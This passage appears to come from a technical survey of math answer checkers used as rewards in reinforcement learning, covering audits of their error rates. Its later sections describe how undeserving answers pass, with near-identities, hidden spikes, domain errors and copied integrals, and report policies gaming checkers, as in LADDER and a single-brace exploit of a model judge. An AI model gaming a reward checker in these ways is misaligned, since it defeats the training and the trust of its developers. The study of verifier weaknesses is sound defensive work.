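TorchRL's wrapper has a different problem. It passes the policy's answer first, but Math-Verify expects the reference answer first. If the reference is the interval (1, 2), Math-Verify rejects the inequality 1 < x < 2, because otherwise a policy could answer "solve this inequality" by repeating the inequality. If the reference is the inequality, it accepts the interval. With the order reversed, and provided that both answers parse, TorchRL's wrapper would accept the copied inequality when the reference is an interval and reject a correct interval when the reference is an inequality.

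### Three answers for π/4

Suppose the reference answer is π/4 and a policy submits arctan(1/2) + arctan(1/3), 0.7854 and 0.79. The arctangent sum is correct. By the addition formula, its tangent is

$$\frac{\frac12+\frac13}{1-\frac12\cdot\frac13}=\frac{5/6}{5/6}=1$$

and the sum lies between 0 and π/2, so it must be π/4. The two decimals are wrong by the standard of equivalence, although 0.7854 is a correct rounding.

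The verdict `math_equal` gives on these answers depends on how it parses π. It first tries SymPy's LaTeX parser, which has traditionally turned `\pi` into a symbol with no numerical value, like x. The cascade then rejects all three answers, including the correct one. SymPy's parser also requires a particular version of the ANTLR package. If that version is missing, the parser raises an exception and the cascade falls back to another parser, latex2sympy, which returns the actual constant. The rest of the example assumes this second case.

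All three answers fail the string comparison. The numeral test doesn't apply because π/4 isn't a plain numeral, so the cascade moves on to SymPy.

| Answer | Value | Difference from π/4 | `equals` | Permitted difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arctan(1/2) + arctan(1/3) | 0.785398163… | 0 | None, unless `simplify` finds the identity | 0.0000785 | Accept |
| 0.7854 | 0.7854 | 0.0000018 | False | 0.0000785 | Accept |
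| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.0046 | False | 0.0000790 | Reject |

For the arctangent sum, `equals` finds no difference however many digits it computes. Minimal polynomials don't help either, because an arctangent is not generally an algebraic number. If `simplify` can't combine the two arctangents, SymPy reaches no verdict, and the checker accepts the correct answer only because of the numerical test at the end.

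The same numerical test accepts 0.7854. SymPy can easily establish that this number differs from π/4, and `equals` returns False, but the difference is about 1/43 of the tolerance. The test rejects 0.79, whose error is about 58 times the tolerance, and even 0.785, which is off by about 0.0004.

The other two implementations reach different verdicts. The PRM800K grader rejects all three answers. It refuses to evaluate the arctangent sum because it contains too many letters, and it rejects 0.7854 and 0.79 because subtracting either from π/4 doesn't give 0. With six decimal places and 15 digits of precision, Math-Verify should accept the arctangent sum because its value matches π/4 in every digit compared. It should reject 0.7854 and 0.79 because π/4 rounds to 0.785398.

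### Where each implementation gives up soundness

| | PRM800K grader | `math_equal` | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Unnumbered | Unnumbered | 0.8.0 |
| Numerical test | Rounds to an integer within 10⁻⁷ | Relative tolerance 10⁻⁴; rounds matrix entries to 3 places | Rounds to 6 places, 15 digits of precision (CAMEL-AI's defaults) |
| Time limit | None | 1 second, off by default | 5 seconds |
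| After an exception | Rejects | Tries the next test, then rejects | Rejects |
| Undecided formula with variables | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Undecided constants | Rejects | Accepts if the values are close enough | Accepts if the digits agree |
| First loss of soundness | String normalisation | Extraction of multiple-choice letters | Removal of units during parsing |

The PRM800K grader comes closest to accepting an answer only when it has proved equivalence. Once it reaches SymPy, it accepts only if the difference between the two expressions simplifies to 0, so most of its false positives arise earlier, when it deletes units and other symbols. Math-Verify also loses information about units before the comparison, and its rounding can cause further false positives. Nearly every stage of `math_equal` can accept a wrong answer, including the final numerical test, which can accept one that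 SymPy has correctly rejected.

Some training code runs the PRM800K grader and then a version of `math_equal`, and accepts an answer if either accepts it, so it has the false positives of both. For answers that contain π, it tries both the usual value of π and 3.14.

When SymPy can't decide whether two formulas containing a variable are equal, as with the hard pairs in Richardson's theorem, all three implementations reject the answer. The floating-point test doesn't apply because a formula in x has no single value. The errors that undecidability makes unavoidable are therefore false negatives. Most of the implementations' false positives come from comparing numerals, units and brackets, for which an exact test exists.

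## How often do these checkers err, and why?

A checker's code shows which errors are possible, but not how often they occur. Xin's September 2026 audit counted errors in four checkers, using 4,990 reference answers and 307,420 verdicts.

### Testing a checker with rewritten answers

To measure a checker's errors, someone normally has to decide which answers are right. Xin avoids this by taking a reference answer and rewriting it with a rule that can't change its meaning, such as turning 1/3 into 12/36 or adding a space. If the checker rejects the result, that is a false negative. Xin also uses rules meant to change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a whole number. If the checker accepts one of those results, that is a false positive. Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing.

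The audit uses 43 rules in 14 categories. Of the reference answers, 2,990 come from GSM8K, MATH (a dataset of competition problems), and Big-Math (a larger collection). Xin generated the other 2,000 in the same style because some forms were too rare in the real data.

Two of the four checkers are configurations of Math-Verify. The default looks for LaTeX, and the other looks only for plain expressions such as 1/2. The third, a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line of code, tidies both answers and compares the strings. The fourth is a cascade that tries string comparison, then a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, then SymPy. Xin scores each checker only on the forms within its stated scope. Deciding which forms are in scope is partly a matter of judgement, and Xin has published the assignments so that others can dispute them.

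| Checker | Equivalent rewrites scored | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| SymPy cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

Every answer used to calculate these percentages was right, so a perfect checker would score 100%. Hugging Face had earlier reported that one evaluation program accepted about 94% of its own reference answers. Xin attributes this figure to the program rather than to the difficulty of the task, because acceptance ranges from 53.8% to 95.2% depending on the checker.

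The inputs were not quite the same, as the second column shows, although Xin describes them as identical. The string normaliser's score leaves out 2,696 rewrites involving sets or unreduced fractions, all of which the normaliser rejected. Including them would lower its acceptance rate to about 87%, level with the cascade's.

Excluding the synthetic answers also changes the rates, to 88.3% for the cascade, 87.8% for the string normaliser, and 84.1% and 57.5% for the two configurations of Math-Verify. The gap between best and worst shrinks from 41 points to 31, and the top two change places, although Xin says that the ordering is preserved. With or without the synthetic answers, the choice of checker matters a great deal.

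The two configurations of Math-Verify disagree on 49.9% of the 31,266 rewrites, or about 15,600. At least 6,000 of these disagreements involve LaTeX forms that the plain-expression configuration doesn't cover. These disagreements still matter in practice, because if a research paper names only "Math-Verify" as its checker, readers can't tell which configuration produced its scores.

### Rejections and missing verdicts

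The SymPy cascade accepted all 27,299 equivalent rewrites that it judged, but it raised a parsing exception on the other 3,967 and gave no verdict. Those included all 2,062 unreduced fractions, which a program could have checked by cross-multiplying if it had parsed them. Some of these exceptions may come from the installation, since Xin fixed the ANTLR parsing package at version 4.13.2 and notes that behavior differs between versions.

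The audit thoroughly tests how checkers read answers but barely tests algebra. The cascade made no errors on the 27,299 rewrites it judged, but this is weak evidence for SymPy, because the string normaliser disagreed with the cascade on only 0.4% of them. Tidying up the strings would have been enough for all but about 110 rewrites.

### Full stops and spaces

Xin found that whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of failures in Math-Verify's default configuration and 74.1% in its plain-expression configuration. Both configurations accept \frac{1}{2} when the reference is \frac{1}{2}, but reject it if the answer ends with a full stop or a line break. Earlier explanations blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, so this result is encouraging for anyone who has to repair a checker.

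The 93.0% depends heavily on the mixture of rewrites, though. Whitespace and punctuation supplied 15,704 of the 31,266 equivalent rewrites, about half. The failure rates within each category give a different impression of Math-Verify's default configuration:

| Kind of rewrite | Number | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sets | 634 | 37.5% |
| Whitespace and punctuation | 15,704 | 37.2% |
| Delimiters, such as resizable brackets | 1,067 | 18.7% |
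| Square roots | 404 | 0.2% |
| Fraction commands, such as \dfrac for \frac | 4,146 | 0% |
| Unreduced fractions | 2,062 | 0% |

A rewritten set was as likely to fail as an answer with a stray full stop. There were just far fewer sets.

The false negative rate depends heavily on the mix of rewrites. In the audit, the default configuration rejected 37.2% of rewrites in the whitespace category and about 2.8% of the others, for an overall rate of 20.1%. If only 5% of a policy's correct answers contained stray whitespace or punctuation, and the rest resembled the other rewrites, the rate would be 0.05 × 37.2% + 0.95 × 2.8% ≈ 4.5%.

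A share as low as 5% is plausible in training, because a policy normally puts its final answer in a box and the full stop that ends the sentence falls outside it. But a checker that has to find the box itself may reject the answer. The default configuration accepted 75.1% of boxed answers, the plain-expression configuration accepted 8.0%, and the string normaliser accepted none, since other code is supposed to extract the answer first. Xin treats these rejections as undocumented differences in scope rather than errors.

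The same differences may explain results that seem contradictory. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) includes a hand-checked example from MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, in which Math-Verify rejected \dfrac{1}{4} as a match for \frac{1}{4}. The two commands differ only in the size of the printed fraction. Xin's default configuration accepted every rewrite of this kind, but the plain-expression configuration rejected 93.8% of them. The rejection in the MATH-500 example was therefore probably due to how someone called the package.

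### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

The one source of false positives the audit reports is the cascade's relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which `math_equal` also uses. The table shows where small errors start to pass.

| Reference answer | Submitted answer | Error | Permitted error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 361 | 1 | 0.0361 | Reject |
| 5,000 | 5,001 | 1 | 0.5001 | Reject |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 1 | 1.0001 | Accept |
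| 250,000 | 250,025 | 25 | 25.0025 | Accept |

Xin's results match this arithmetic. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers for references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 for references of 10,000 or more. The other three checkers, which have no relative tolerance, rejected every off-by-one answer.

Overall, the cascade accepted 206 of 1,287 off-by-one answers, or 16.0%. This average is nearly useless for predicting what will happen in training. The rate would be zero on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but 100% on counting problems with answers in the millions, where an answer could be off by 100 or more and still pass.

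People and models do make off-by-one errors, for example by counting fence posts instead of the gaps between them. A stricter tolerance would only raise the size of answer at which these errors start to pass, to about one million for a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

Xin found a single mechanism, but the others could still be harmful. The audit did not include `math_equal`, which accepts a closed interval for an open one, or the PRM800K grader, which deletes exponents. Xin also worked alone and audited only open-source checkers. The audit involved no training runs, so it can't show whether any of these errors affects what a model learns.

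### Errors on answers that models wrote

Cai and colleagues counted checker errors on 500 responses by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, to the problems in MATH-500. They compared a rule-based checker with a model judge, a second language model that reads the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct.

| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
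| Rule-based checker | 52 | 0 |
| Model judge | 81 | 168 |

One of the 52 rejected answers was 0.028672, for a problem about the chance that exactly four of seven islands have treasure. It exactly equals the reference answer, 448/15625. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ⋯ + 99 − 100, which equals −50, the judge accepted a response that contained only a garbled copy of the problem and a long series of empty boxes.

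Cai and colleagues give these counts as shares of all 500 responses, so they report 52 as 10.4%. The error rates ρ₀ and ρ₁ must be higher, because they are shares of only the wrong answers and only the right answers, respectively. Assuming that both methods graded the same 500 responses, at most 332 were right, because the judge accepted 168 wrong ones. The rule-based checker therefore rejected at least 52/332, or about 16%, of the right answers. At least 81 responses were right, so at most 419 were wrong, and the judge accepted at least 168/419, or 40%, of them.

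The rule-based checker accepted none of the 168 wrong answers, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that it is sound. Its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.8% at the 95% confidence level. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that over 99% of the answers accepted by three rule-based checkers were right, although the checkers recognized only 86% of right answers on average.

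### Why the published rates differ so much

The rates differ partly because they have different denominators. Suppose 60 of 100 responses are right, and a checker rejects 6 of these and all 40 wrong ones. Its false negatives make up 6% of all responses, 10% of right answers and 13% of rejections. If a better model gets 90 right, and the checker again rejects a tenth of the right answers and all the wrong ones, false negatives make up 47% of rejections, although the checker is no worse. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were right. This is a share of rejections, so it is not comparable with Xin's rates.

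The answers also differ. Xin's rewrites stay close to the reference, whereas a model may answer in words, use another unit, or give an inequality where the reference is an interval. The false negative rate on real outputs could be higher or lower than in the audit, depending on the model and its instructions. Xin argues that the audit's rates are a lower bound because real outputs include these harder cases, but real outputs may also contain far fewer stray full stops and line breaks.

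Tests built from constructed rewrites have known correct verdicts, but they don't reflect how often each form occurs in real outputs. Testing on real outputs solves that problem, but someone has to decide whether each output is right, and the reference itself may be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a model's answers that had been marked wrong as deliberately false labels. In fact, 16.4% of them were correct, and had been marked wrong because the original reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

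### Sorting the errors by cause

Xin's rates and sample sizes together imply about 22,200 false negatives across the four checkers. A rewrite that defeated three checkers counts three times.

| Cause | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting: whitespace, punctuation, dollar signs, delimiters, ways of typing a root | about 17,300 | 0 |
| Parsing: the cascade raised an exception | 3,967 | 0 |
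| Notation: decimals against fractions, sets | about 1,000 | 0 |
| Tolerance | 0 | 206 |
| Failed simplification | 0 recorded | 0 |
| Undecidable equality | 0 | 0 |

Formatting and parsing account for about 95% of the false negatives. The cause of the errors in the third row is less clear, because they could come from the parser or from a comparison that the checker never runs. But converting a terminating decimal to a fraction is elementary arithmetic, and comparing finite sets of numbers is rarely much harder.

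In real outputs, too, Xu and colleagues identify differences in language, formatting and notation as the main causes of false negatives. Cai and colleagues' treasure problem needed only a division. In another case from *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, two graders rejected the answer C because the reference was (C). Extraction can matter as much as comparison. According to Gupta and Joshi, changing how a program finds the final answer can shift a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points.

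None of the errors in these studies can be traced to undecidability. Strictly speaking, none could be, because no single pair of expressions is undecidable. A looser test is whether a checker ran out of time or methods on a pair from a class like E⁺. Xin recorded timeouts separately from crashes, so such a case in the cascade would have appeared as a timeout or a rejection, but all of the cascade's failures on equivalent rewrites were parsing exceptions.

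The zero for failed simplification is weaker evidence, because Xin's rules never turn sin 2x into 2 sin x cos x, or π/4 into arctan(1/2) + arctan(1/3), although both changes preserve the meaning and would fit the method. An audit with a few hundred such rewrites would measure how often `simplify` fails on identities that a good student could prove, and that number is probably not zero. Undecidability would not explain such failures, since known methods can settle both examples.

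### How rare the difficult forms are

Sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of the answers that Xin took from existing datasets, or about three of 2,990. The audit therefore needed synthetic ones, and its figures for sets depend almost entirely on them. Because these forms are so rare, a checker's weakness on them has little effect on its average. Even if a policy rewrote every such answer in one of Xin's ways, a checker that rejected 37.5% of them would reject only about one in 2,700 of the policy's right answers.

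However, the datasets are not a representative sample of mathematics. GSM8K consists of word problems with numerical answers, and Xu and colleagues note that developers often exclude problems whose answers are hard to verify. Intervals are common in school algebra, where any quadratic inequality can produce one. Their near absence from the datasets suggests that developers have selected problems to suit the checkers, and the same selection would remove formulas that combine sines with absolute values. Low error rates on today's data are therefore weak evidence of how the same checkers would perform if developers trained on problems whose answers are conditions, families of solutions or functions.

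## Which undeserving answers can pass an equality test?

The audits measured how checkers handle ordinary answers, not answers chosen to pass. An undeserving answer can pass if it is numerically very close to the reference, right for only some values of its variables, or too complicated for the software to analyze. A copy of the question can also pass. It isn't a false positive, because it equals the reference, but a policy that submits it hasn't solved the problem.

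### Numbers that nearly agree

The easiest way to make a wrong answer that passes is to add a small error to the correct one, for example by writing 0.500000001 for 1/2. A relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ allows an error of up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ here, which is 50,000 times the actual error of 10⁻⁹. A checker that used exact fractions would reject the answer.

Other near misses are coincidences between familiar constants. The fraction 355/113 is a well-known approximation to π. Davis (2021), in *A Flawed Dataset for Symbolic Equation Verification*, mentions Ramanujan's observation that 22π⁴ is almost 2143. *Finite models for positive combinatorial and exponential algebra* (2024) gives the example of π + 20 and e^π, which differ by less than 0.001. The most extreme well-known case is e^(π√163), which is less than a trillionth below the integer 262,537,412,640,768,744.

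The last column of the table gives the number of significant digits at which the two rounded values first differ.

| Reference | Submitted answer | Gap | Relative gap | Same to six decimal places? | Digits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^π | π + 20 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | No | 5 |
| π | 355/113 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes | 8 |
| 1/2 | 0.500000001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Yes | 9 |
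| 2143 | 22π⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | No | 10 |
| π | (2143/22)^(1/4) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes | 10 |
| 262,537,412,640,768,744 | e^(π√163) | 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | Yes | 30 |

A relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ accepts all six. Rounding to six decimal places rejects only two, and the result can depend on how the same coincidence is written. Rounding separates 22π⁴ from 2143 but not π from (2143/22)^(1/4), because dividing by 22 and taking the fourth root makes the gap too small to show up in six decimal places.

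Ordinary floating-point arithmetic, with about 16 digits, can distinguish every pair except the last. Near 262,537,412,640,768,744, consecutive floating-point numbers are 32 apart, so the format can't store this integer exactly. SymPy can raise its working precision when digits cancel, so it should find the gap if it subtracts the two numbers before rounding. A cascade that falls back on a floating-point comparison would still accept the answer.

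*BootLoops* (2026), a toolkit for exact calculations in physics, sets a much stricter standard. It accepts a formula for an integral only if the relative error is below 10⁻³⁰ at every test point, none of which was used to derive the formula. That threshold would reject e^(π√163) as a match for its nearest integer, though the relative error is only about three times the limit. It would still accept π + 10⁻⁴⁰ for π, and *BootLoops* acknowledges that such agreement is not a symbolic proof. At any fixed precision, some wrong numbers are indistinguishable from the reference. A checker can rule them out only where there is a known lower bound on the difference between unequal answers, as there is for surds.

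### Right for only some values

Suppose a problem asks for the simplest form of √(x²) for real x. The right answer is |x|. SymPy's guide to assumptions notes that the answer x is wrong for every negative number. The error is large when x is far below zero, so a stricter tolerance would not help. Whether the checker accepts this answer depends on which values it allows x to take.

SymPy treats x as a complex number unless the programmer specifies otherwise, and it leaves √(x²) as it is. If the programmer declares x real, √(x²) becomes |x|. If the programmer declares x positive, both √(x²) and |x| become x as soon as SymPy builds the expression. If the right answer is |x| and a student answers x, the difference between them is then 0 before any test has run.

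A designer might declare every variable positive to avoid rejecting right answers about logarithms. The rule ln(xy) = ln x + ln y holds for positive x and y, but it can fail when both are negative. *Basics of expressions in SymPy* gives the example of −2 and −3, where the logarithm of the product is ln 6 but the sum of the logarithms is ln 2 + ln 3 + 2πi. SymPy therefore does not expand ln(xy) for general symbols, but it will if the programmer declares them positive or passes the option `force=True`.

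The rule ln(xⁿ) = n ln x has the same problem. According to the documentation of Diofant, a Python library derived from SymPy, neither rule holds for arbitrary complex numbers, and the software applies them only where the assumptions on the symbols justify it. Over the real numbers, ln(x²) is defined for every nonzero x, but 2 ln x is defined only for positive x. The correct rewrite of ln(x²) is 2 ln|x|, and students often forget the absolute value bars.

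The `PowerExpand` function in Mathematica, a commercial computer algebra system, rewrites (ab)ᶜ as aᶜbᶜ. Wolfram's *Algebraic Manipulation* warns that this is generally correct only if a and b are positive real numbers, but that the function does it regardless. For a = b = −1 and c = 1/2, the left side is √1 = 1 and the right side is i · i = −1. A checker that called `PowerExpand` on both answers would recognize more right answers, but it would also accept aᶜbᶜ in place of (ab)ᶜ when a and b can be negative.

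SymPy can cancel common factors without any assumption about the variable. The expression x²/x has no value at x = 0, but SymPy normally turns it into x while building the expression. Testing x = 0 afterwards doesn't reveal this because the division is gone. Similarly, SymPy's *Simplification* shows `simplify` reducing a fraction with denominator x² + 2x + 1 to x − 1, although the fraction is undefined at x = −1.

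| Right answer | Submitted answer | Where they differ | What makes SymPy treat them as equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(x²) | x | x < 0 | Declaring x positive |
| ln(xy) | ln x + ln y | x and y both negative | Declaring x and y positive, or forced expansion |
| ln(x²) | 2 ln x | x < 0 | Declaring x positive, or forced expansion |
| x²/x | x | x = 0 | Nothing further |
| (x³ + x² − x − 1)/(x² + 2x + 1) | x − 1 | x = −1 | Nothing further |

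Most teachers would accept the last two, unless the question was about where the function is defined. The first three are harder to excuse, but they are correct if the problem says that x and y are lengths. A checker that applies one assumption to an entire dataset will make errors whichever assumption it uses.

### How long is an undecidable answer?

The hard expressions in Richardson's theorem contain a polynomial that encodes the halting problem. Mathematicians know explicit polynomials of this kind, so we can estimate how much a policy would have to write.

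James Jones described several universal Diophantine equations in 1982. Such an equation has a few parameters that can be set to make it represent any listable set, including the set of halting programs. The number of unknowns trades off against the degree. Bayer and David (2025), in *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations*, cite universal equations with 58 unknowns and degree 4, and with 9 unknowns and degree 1.64 × 10⁴⁵, where the unknowns are natural numbers. Their own result uses 11 unknowns, which can be any integers, and a degree of about 10⁶³. They verified its main construction with the proof assistant Isabelle.

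Equations with few unknowns are useless for this purpose because nobody could evaluate them: even 2 raised to the power 1.64 × 10⁴⁵ has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ digits. The version with degree 4 is much more manageable. Hermann (2024), in *Any chance to compute system of Diophantine exquations in 26 variables*, a message to the PARI/GP algebra program's mailing list, quotes Jones's instructions for building it. One starts with 37 conditions on 53 variables, eliminates 17 of the variables by substitution, and introduces 22 new ones for intermediate results. All the conditions then have degree 2, and adding up their squares gives a single equation of degree 4. Hermann asks whether anyone has written the system out.

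According to *On Variable-Bounded Non-Linear Expansions of Presburger Arithmetic* (2026), which relies on Jones's result, at most 100 arithmetic operations are enough for this equation. That makes a rough estimate of the length possible:

1. A hundred operations connect about a hundred symbols. Some parts may have to appear more than once when the equation is written on a single line, so allow 200.
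2. The unknowns must be positive integers, but the sine construction accepts all integers. Bayer and David use the fact that every natural number has the form a² + b² + c² + c for some integers a, b and c. Replacing each unknown with 1 + a² + b² + c² + c gives 3 × 58 = 174 integer unknowns.
3. To get a function of x alone, replace each new unknown with an expression such as x sin x³⁴⁷, which takes about 14 characters in LaTeX. Each of the 200 symbols then expands to about 75 characters, or 15,000 in total.
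4. The sum of 174 squared sines adds about 4,700 characters. The weight in front of it needs a sum of 174 squares, which adds about 3,100.

The total is around 23,000 characters, or roughly nine printed pages, plus the digits of the parameters that identify the program. Wolfram Science describes a different universal equation with 79 variables, some of them in exponents, but it would probably not be shorter. A language model can write a response of this length, so a length limit might not exclude such an answer.

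Suppose the reference is this function A and the policy submits |A|. The PRM800K grader would not evaluate the expressions because they contain too many different letters. `math_equal` would find no difference at its sample points, but `simplify` would almost certainly not reduce |A| − A to 0. The checker would then reject the answer, or run for a very long time if its time limit was off.

*ASyMOB* (2025), a benchmark for symbolic mathematics, validates answers both by simplifying the difference between two expressions with SymPy and by substituting random numbers into them. Random substitution would not distinguish |A| from A, because A can be negative only when all 174 coordinates are very close to an integer solution. A checker that treats numerical agreement as sufficient would therefore accept |A|. Whether that is an error depends on whether the encoded program halts.

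A policy would gain nothing from all this work, because the short answer |10¹⁰⁰ − x| wrongly passes the same numerical test when the correct answer is 10¹⁰⁰ − x, and the equivalence of those two expressions is decidable.

### Davis's argument, and answers chosen to defeat it

Davis argues that undecidability hardly matters in practice because undecidable cases are "exceedingly rare". He was criticizing a dataset of true and false equations that other researchers had built to test neural networks. The best reported accuracy on such equations was about 98%, and Davis thought a program of a few lines could do better. The program picks random values for the variables, evaluates both sides in floating-point arithmetic, and labels the equation true if the results differ by less than a small number ε.

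To test sin²(sin x) + cos²(sin x) = 1, Davis tries x = 1.6 and gets exactly 1 on the left. If the second exponent is 3 instead of 2, the left side comes to 0.8657, so the test rejects the false equation for any ε below 0.13. He guesses that this method is 99.9999% accurate.

The method works well because two different analytic functions agree only at isolated points, and a random real number has zero probability of being one of them. Most wrong answers also differ from the right one by much more than ε, so one random point is usually enough to reveal a missing factor of 2 or a wrong sign.

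Davis also lists cases in which the method fails:

- With x = 10⁹ and y = 10⁻⁹, rounding turns (x + y) − x into 0. The program then accepts (x + y) − x = 0, which is false, and rejects (x + y) − x = y, which is true.
- The number 10^(10^10) is too large for floating-point arithmetic, so the program can't evaluate its sine and cosine to confirm that their squares add up to 1.
- Near-identities such as 22π⁴ ≈ 2143 can be closer than ε.
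- As expressions get longer, the chance that floating-point evaluation gives a reliable result falls towards zero.

These cases are rare among equations generated by a fixed random procedure, and Davis claims no more than that. But an adversary who wants a wrong answer to pass can choose such a case every time. If the tolerance ε is 10⁻⁶, for example, a correct formula with 10⁻⁹ added to it is wrong but passes the test at every point. Reducing ε makes the checker reject right answers because of rounding errors.

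A wrong answer can also be far off in a place where the test is unlikely to look. Suppose the reference is x² and the policy submits

$$x^2+e^{-(10^6(x-2))^2}$$

At x = 2, the submitted function differs from x² by exactly 1, but the error exceeds 10⁻⁶ only when x is within about 0.0000037 of 2. If the checker picks points uniformly between −10 and 10, each has about one chance in 2.7 million of landing there, and the chance that at least one of a thousand points does is less than 1 in 2,000. The function is analytic and differs from x² at every point, but at x = 3 the difference has more than 400 billion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

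Davis's argument therefore supports using random evaluation to measure accuracy on ordinary answers. It provides much less assurance when the answers come from a process that favors whatever the checker accepts. In these examples, the checker fails because it treats "no difference found" as "equal". SymPy's `equals` method doesn't do this, so it would not accept the answer with the hidden spike on numerical evidence alone.

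### Copying the question

Take the problem of finding the area under the line y = x between 0 and 1, and suppose the policy submits

$$\int_0^1 x\,dx$$

If a question asks for an integral whose value is 1/2, the policy can repeat the integral as its answer. The integral is equal to 1/2, so a complete checker has to accept it. SymPy can evaluate the integral and then find that the difference is 0. With a harder integral, SymPy might fail to find a formula but still compute digits that match the reference. A better equality test rewards this copying more reliably. The policy can also copy the expression from questions that say "evaluate the sum", "find the limit" or "simplify this expression".

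*LADDER* (2025) documents what appears to be a real case. The project used reinforcement learning to train models on integration problems, with a checker that compared each answer numerically at several points and had a two-second limit. In early iterations, models could exploit weaknesses in the checker by writing trivial solutions "like the integration symbol itself" or other degenerate forms, so the developers added a check for them. The quoted phrase could mean an unevaluated copy of the integral or a bare symbol that the checker mishandled. Both would earn a reward without any integration, but only the first would pass a perfect equality test.

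### Requiring a closed or simplified form

A designer can exclude answers that merely copy the question by requiring a closed form, which can be defined by listing the permitted functions and constants. A program can then search the expression tree and reject any answer that contains an integral sign, a sum sign or a function outside the list. This check always finishes, even for expressions whose equality is undecidable, because it depends only on how the answer is written.

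The list is hard to choose. The error function erf, for example, is a name for a certain integral. *BootLoops* requires a formula over a declared alphabet of functions, but allows a constant to be written as a convergent integral if the search finds no simpler expression. This makes sense in physics, where some constants have no other known description, but in a calculus exercise it would let through an integral copied from the question.

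Whether an answer counts as a closed form can also depend on the question. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses a language model to judge this. Hypergeometric functions are defined by series in which the ratio of successive terms is a rational function of the term's index. If a problem gives such a series, the benchmark's rules treat a hypergeometric answer as a restatement, but the same answer can count as a closed form if the problem gives an integral. A checker with a fixed list of allowed functions can't make this distinction unless it also takes the problem as input.

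The benchmark's rules also forbid bare decimals as answers. This rule is necessary because each closed-form problem gives the value to five significant figures as a guide for the model. Rounding to five figures changes a number by at most 5 parts in 100,000, so a checker with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would accept the number printed in the question.

"Simplified" is even less precise. SymPy's documentation page *Simplify* states that simplification "is not a well defined term" and that the function's methods may change between versions. A designer can instead require particular properties that a program can check, such as a fraction in lowest terms or no square factor under a square root. No program can check whether an answer is the shortest equivalent expression for every expression in Richardson's class with the absolute value added. An expression there is zero everywhere exactly when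 its shortest equivalent is the single symbol 0, so such a program could solve the zero problem, which is undecidable for this class.

### What the policy has to know

The danger an undeserving answer poses in training depends on what the policy must know before it can write it.

| Submitted answer | What the policy needs | Can it earn reward without solving the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference plus 10⁻⁹, or a near-identity | The reference value to within the tolerance | Only if it can get the value another way |
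| A rough decimal | The first few digits | Yes, if estimating is easier than solving |
| A formula with a domain error | A derivation that works for some values | Partly |
| The reference plus a hard expression | The reference formula | No |
| A copied integral or sum | The question | Yes |

A policy that can derive the answer 2 gains nothing by writing 2.000000001, because both earn the same reward. Likewise, it gains nothing by replacing π with (2143/22)^(1/4) or by attaching an undecidable term to the reference formula. These false positives take more work to produce than the right answer.

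However, a solver can approximate a value closely enough to pass without deriving it. For ∫₀¹ x² dx, the midpoint rule with sixty strips gives 1/3 − 1/43,200, which is within a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. When an integral has a difficult closed form, approximating it may be far easier than finding the formula. Some tolerances are much wider. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) counted numeric answers as correct within 5%, which would admit 3 for π.

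Ren and colleagues found that language models often reach right answers by search or guesswork. An automatic judge flagged such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of solutions to olympiad problems, and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. In one case, the problem gave a 32-digit product of six consecutive primes. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found the primes. Calling this a shortcut is debatable, since multiplying the primes proves that the answer is right, but the case shows how a policy can obtain a reference value without using the method the problem was meant to test. They also found that problems with short, easily verified answers, which suit automatic checkers best, were especially prone to shortcuts.

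A policy can pass an equality test with a domain error without knowing the reference value or doing any search. It might mistakenly write x instead of |x|, and a checker that assumes positive variables will reward that mistake on every problem of that type. The policy then has no incentive to learn the difference.

Copying the question requires the least knowledge, and it works equally well on problems the policy can't solve. On a problem where every genuine attempt fails, a single copied integral would be the only answer accepted, and GRPO would reinforce it strongly. Model judges can also be exploited this way. Huang and colleagues saw a policy earn reward from a fine-tuned model judge by writing a single character such as an opening brace, while the rule-based checker's rewards stayed close to those of a stronger model used as a reference.

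## Can a policy in training find and use these gaps?

GRPO learns only from answers that the policy samples, so a gap in the checker matters only if the policy samples an answer that uses it and the update then makes similar answers more likely.

### How often a rare answer comes up

Suppose that, on average, one in a million of the policy's attempts gives a particular answer that the checker wrongly accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models for 500 steps with 256 attempts per step, or 128,000 attempts in total. In a run of that length, the answer would appear 0.128 times on average, and the chance of it appearing at least once would be about 12%.

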